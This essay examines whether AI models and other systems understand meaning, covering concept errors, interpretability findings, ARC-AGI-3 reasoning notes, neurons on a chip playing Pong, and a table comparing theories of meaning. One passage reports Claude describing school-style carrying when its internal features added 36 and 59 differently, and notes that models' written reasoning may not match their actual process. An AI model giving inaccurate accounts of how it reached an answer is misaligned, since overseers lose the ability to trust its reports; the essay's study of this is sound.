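People make related mistakes, though. In the early 1990s the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur gave his students simple questions about forces. They could recite Newton's third law, which implies that a lorry and a car push each other equally hard when they collide, but many thought the lorry would push harder. One student asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught the class or the way the student usually thought about these things. We would say these students partly understood the law, so it would be unfair to say that a model making the same mistake understood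 nothing.

The poem is odder, since GPT-4o could recognise the mistake it had just made. The mistake might have been a slip. If such errors disappear when the model has time to draft and check its work, it probably had the concept and misapplied it. DeepSeek-R1, one of the seven models, wrote out its reasoning before answering and still made errors of this kind, which is evidence that not all of them are slips. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates do not apply to current models, but the test does. A system that understands a concept should be able to define it, recognise it and use it, and its mistakes in one task should help to predict its mistakes in another.

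### Pushing the needle

Two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, liken studying a language model to learn about human language to studying a Cessna to learn about birds. They compare models and people using four questions from research on animal behaviour: how a trait develops, how it works, how it evolved and what it is for. They find that the two are alike only in some of the functions language serves. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's sentences as evidence of how children learn to talk. But a Cessna flies without flapping its wings, so a difference in mechanism is not enough to show that a chatbot doesn't understand. A critic would also need to say which mechanism understanding requires, and why.

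Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz make a proposal of this kind in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They suggest that understanding consists in connecting things, and they distinguish three levels of it by what researchers find inside a model:

| Level | What the model has inside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that responds to many appearances of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to its name in several languages and to pictures of it |
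| State of the world | Links between features that record facts and keep track of changes | The record of the board in the Othello model |
| Principled | A compact procedure that replaces many separate facts | A procedure for adding numbers |

Neel Nanda and colleagues found a clear case of the last level in 2023. They trained a small network to add two numbers "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The network saw only 30 per cent of the possible sums. It first memorised these and failed on the rest, but after much more training it could do nearly all of them. The researchers found that it had begun to treat each number as an angle and to combine the angles of *a* and *b* with a rule from trigonometry,

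cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *w* sets how far round the circle each step goes. When they removed the few values of *w* that the network relied on, it could no longer add.

As with the Othello model, changing or removing part of a network gives better evidence than finding information in it, because the network may not use that information. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that features for Texas were active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model worked out the state and then its capital, rather than simply associating Dallas with Austin.

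Coelho Mollo and Millière think any good theory of what a network's states mean should help us predict the results of such changes. Even if the predictions succeed, the features might concern the place or just the word "Texas" and its associations. To help tell which, researchers can check whether the same features respond to a map, a photograph or a description that avoids the name. But as the Twin Earth models show, some facts about reference could never appear in the vectors.

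Models also combine methods in ways people don't. The Anthropic team found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Beckmann and Queloz accept that such mixtures make a model's understanding, if it has any, different from ours.

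Claude's mistaken account of its own arithmetic is a reason for caution about some of the newest evidence, which also relies on models' own words. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compared the two models' written reasoning with a correct strategy for each game to find where the models went wrong. In September, ARC Prize published notes that GPT-6 Astra had written for itself in a compact code, such as one recording the turn and the player's position and direction. These notes may not match the process behind the model's moves. Researchers could check by changing "facing west" to "facing east" in the notes and seeing whether the next move changed to fit. This check is harder with the other harness, which preserves reasoning that outsiders can't see.

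### What would living tissue have to explain?

A critic could accept all these results and still say that nothing without a nervous system understands. In another comment on the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wolfgang Stegemann argues that machines do not understand, however elaborate their causal connections, because no causal description fully captures understanding.

If that is true, a machine that understands nothing could do anything that a machine with understanding could do, and could work the same way inside. Each result would then be equally likely on either hypothesis, so no result would change the odds. Stegemann's claim might still be true, and he could defend it with a philosophical argument. But he could not cite a chatbot's mistakes as evidence for it, because by his own account perfect answers would make no difference.

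Gomes and Shyam raise a further problem for the idea of a "semantic zombie", a system that behaves exactly as if its words meant something to it when they do not. Some philosophers think a being could behave like us without being conscious, if consciousness has no effect on behaviour. It is harder to argue that a being could behave like us without internal states that represent things, since the usual reason for believing in those states is that they explain behaviour.

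To make the nervous-system view testable, its proponents have to name something that nervous systems have and predict what a system without it will be unable to do. Freeman's version could meet this standard. If meaning comes from a history of pursuing goals and learning from the results, a system without that history might be slow to make sense of new surroundings, however much it had read. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, and GPT-6 Astra's result counts against the prediction, at least for simple games. Freeman could correctly reply that the model was pursuing a goal people had given it, but he would then need to say what a machine with its own goals could do that this one cannot.

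Testing a version that requires living tissue would take a different experiment. Surgeons could replace some of an animal's neurons with devices that fire in the same way but lack the chemistry. Defenders of the view might predict that the animal could no longer learn what a new smell means. If it went on learning as before, they would have to give up the prediction or stop claiming that the chemistry makes a detectable difference.

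### Neurons that play Pong

If living neurons are special, we might expect to see signs of it when they work outside a brain. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered in electrodes, in a system they called DishBrain. They connected the chip to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position to the neurons, and activity in certain areas moved the paddle up or down.

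When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of stimulation. When it missed, they received several seconds of unpredictable stimulation. The researchers reasoned that neurons would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. The cultures managed longer rallies later in a 20-minute session than in its first five minutes, while cultures that received no such feedback did not improve. Even for the cultures that improved, most rallies remained very short.

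The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". The researchers meant only that the neurons responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, a definition that a simple learning program might also meet. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and many other scientists objected in the same journal that the experiment did not support claims of intelligence or sentience. They were right that a small improvement at Pong is not enough to show either. In 2024 Vincent Strong, William Holderbaum and Yoshikatsu Hayashi connected a similar game to a soft, salty gel. The gel has no cells, but its play improved by up to 10 per cent, apparently because charged particles moving inside it preserved a trace of earlier stimulation.

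To test whether the neurons' activity was about the ball, experimenters could wait until the culture had learned to play, then send the ball's position through different electrodes. If the culture relearned quickly and the same internal pattern came back for the same position, the pattern would be tracking the ball and not just particular pulses. This would be better evidence than a longer rally, and experimenters could run the same test on the gel for comparison.

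### Four systems compared

The theories can be applied to four cases: a chatbot trained on text and feedback, a robot trained on images, language and action, a digital simulation of a rat's brain, and the neurons on a chip. Nobody has simulated a rat's whole brain in detail. In 2015 Henry Markram and colleagues simulated about 31,000 neurons of a rat's cortex, out of some 200 million in its brain. Few defenders of these theories have discussed all four systems, so some verdicts below are inferences from what they say about other cases.

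| Theory | Chatbot | Robot | Simulated rat brain | Neurons on a chip | What would change a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman: meaning comes from pursuing goals and learning | No meaning of its own | Not while people set all its goals | Possible, if it controls a body and has its own needs | Doubtful, since the goal came from the experimenters | A machine that forms new goals and changes them as it learns |
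| Integrated information theory | None on an ordinary computer | None on an ordinary computer | None on an ordinary computer | Perhaps a little | Measurements showing that the hardware is, or is not, integrated |
| Searle: meaning needs the brain's causal powers | None | None | None | Possible | Finding the process in brains that causes understanding, and then finding it in a machine |
| Harnad: words need grounding in sensing and acting | No understanding | Not yet, though some words may be grounded | None without a real body | No words to understand | A robot that passes T3 |
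| Teleosemantics | Some states refer | Some states refer, with a stronger case | Depends on where its connections came from | Perhaps, if feedback selected states for tracking the ball | Evidence that training selected the states for something else |
| Reference from the history of words | Its words may refer | Its words may refer | No words | No words | Evidence that the system does not use words as a member of the community |
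| Meaning from conceptual roles | Partial | Partial, with links to perception | About as much as a rat | Very little | Finding that its internal states lack the expected relations |

The theories disagree most sharply about the simulated rat. Even if it controlled a robotic body and behaved just like a rat, its states would mean nothing according to integrated information theory. That could change if the same simulation ran on a chip wired like a brain, even with no change in the rat's behaviour. According to teleosemantics, meaning would depend on the simulation's history, not the chip's wiring. If engineers had copied the connections from a rat that had learned to find cheese, the simulated state that responds to cheese might keep its function, as a copied language model presumably does. If they had chosen the connections at random and got the same brain by luck, the simulated rat would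 be another Swampman and would have to learn before any of its states meant cheese.

The robot is the easiest case to investigate now. Engineers have records of which attempts its training rewarded, and they can change its internal states while it works. They could find the state that is active when it reaches for a cup, alter it to match the state for a spoon, and see which object the robot picks up. If it reached for the spoon, and training had kept the spoon state because it helped the robot pick up spoons, that state would be about spoons according to teleosemantics. Searle would accept the same result and still say that the robot understood nothing.
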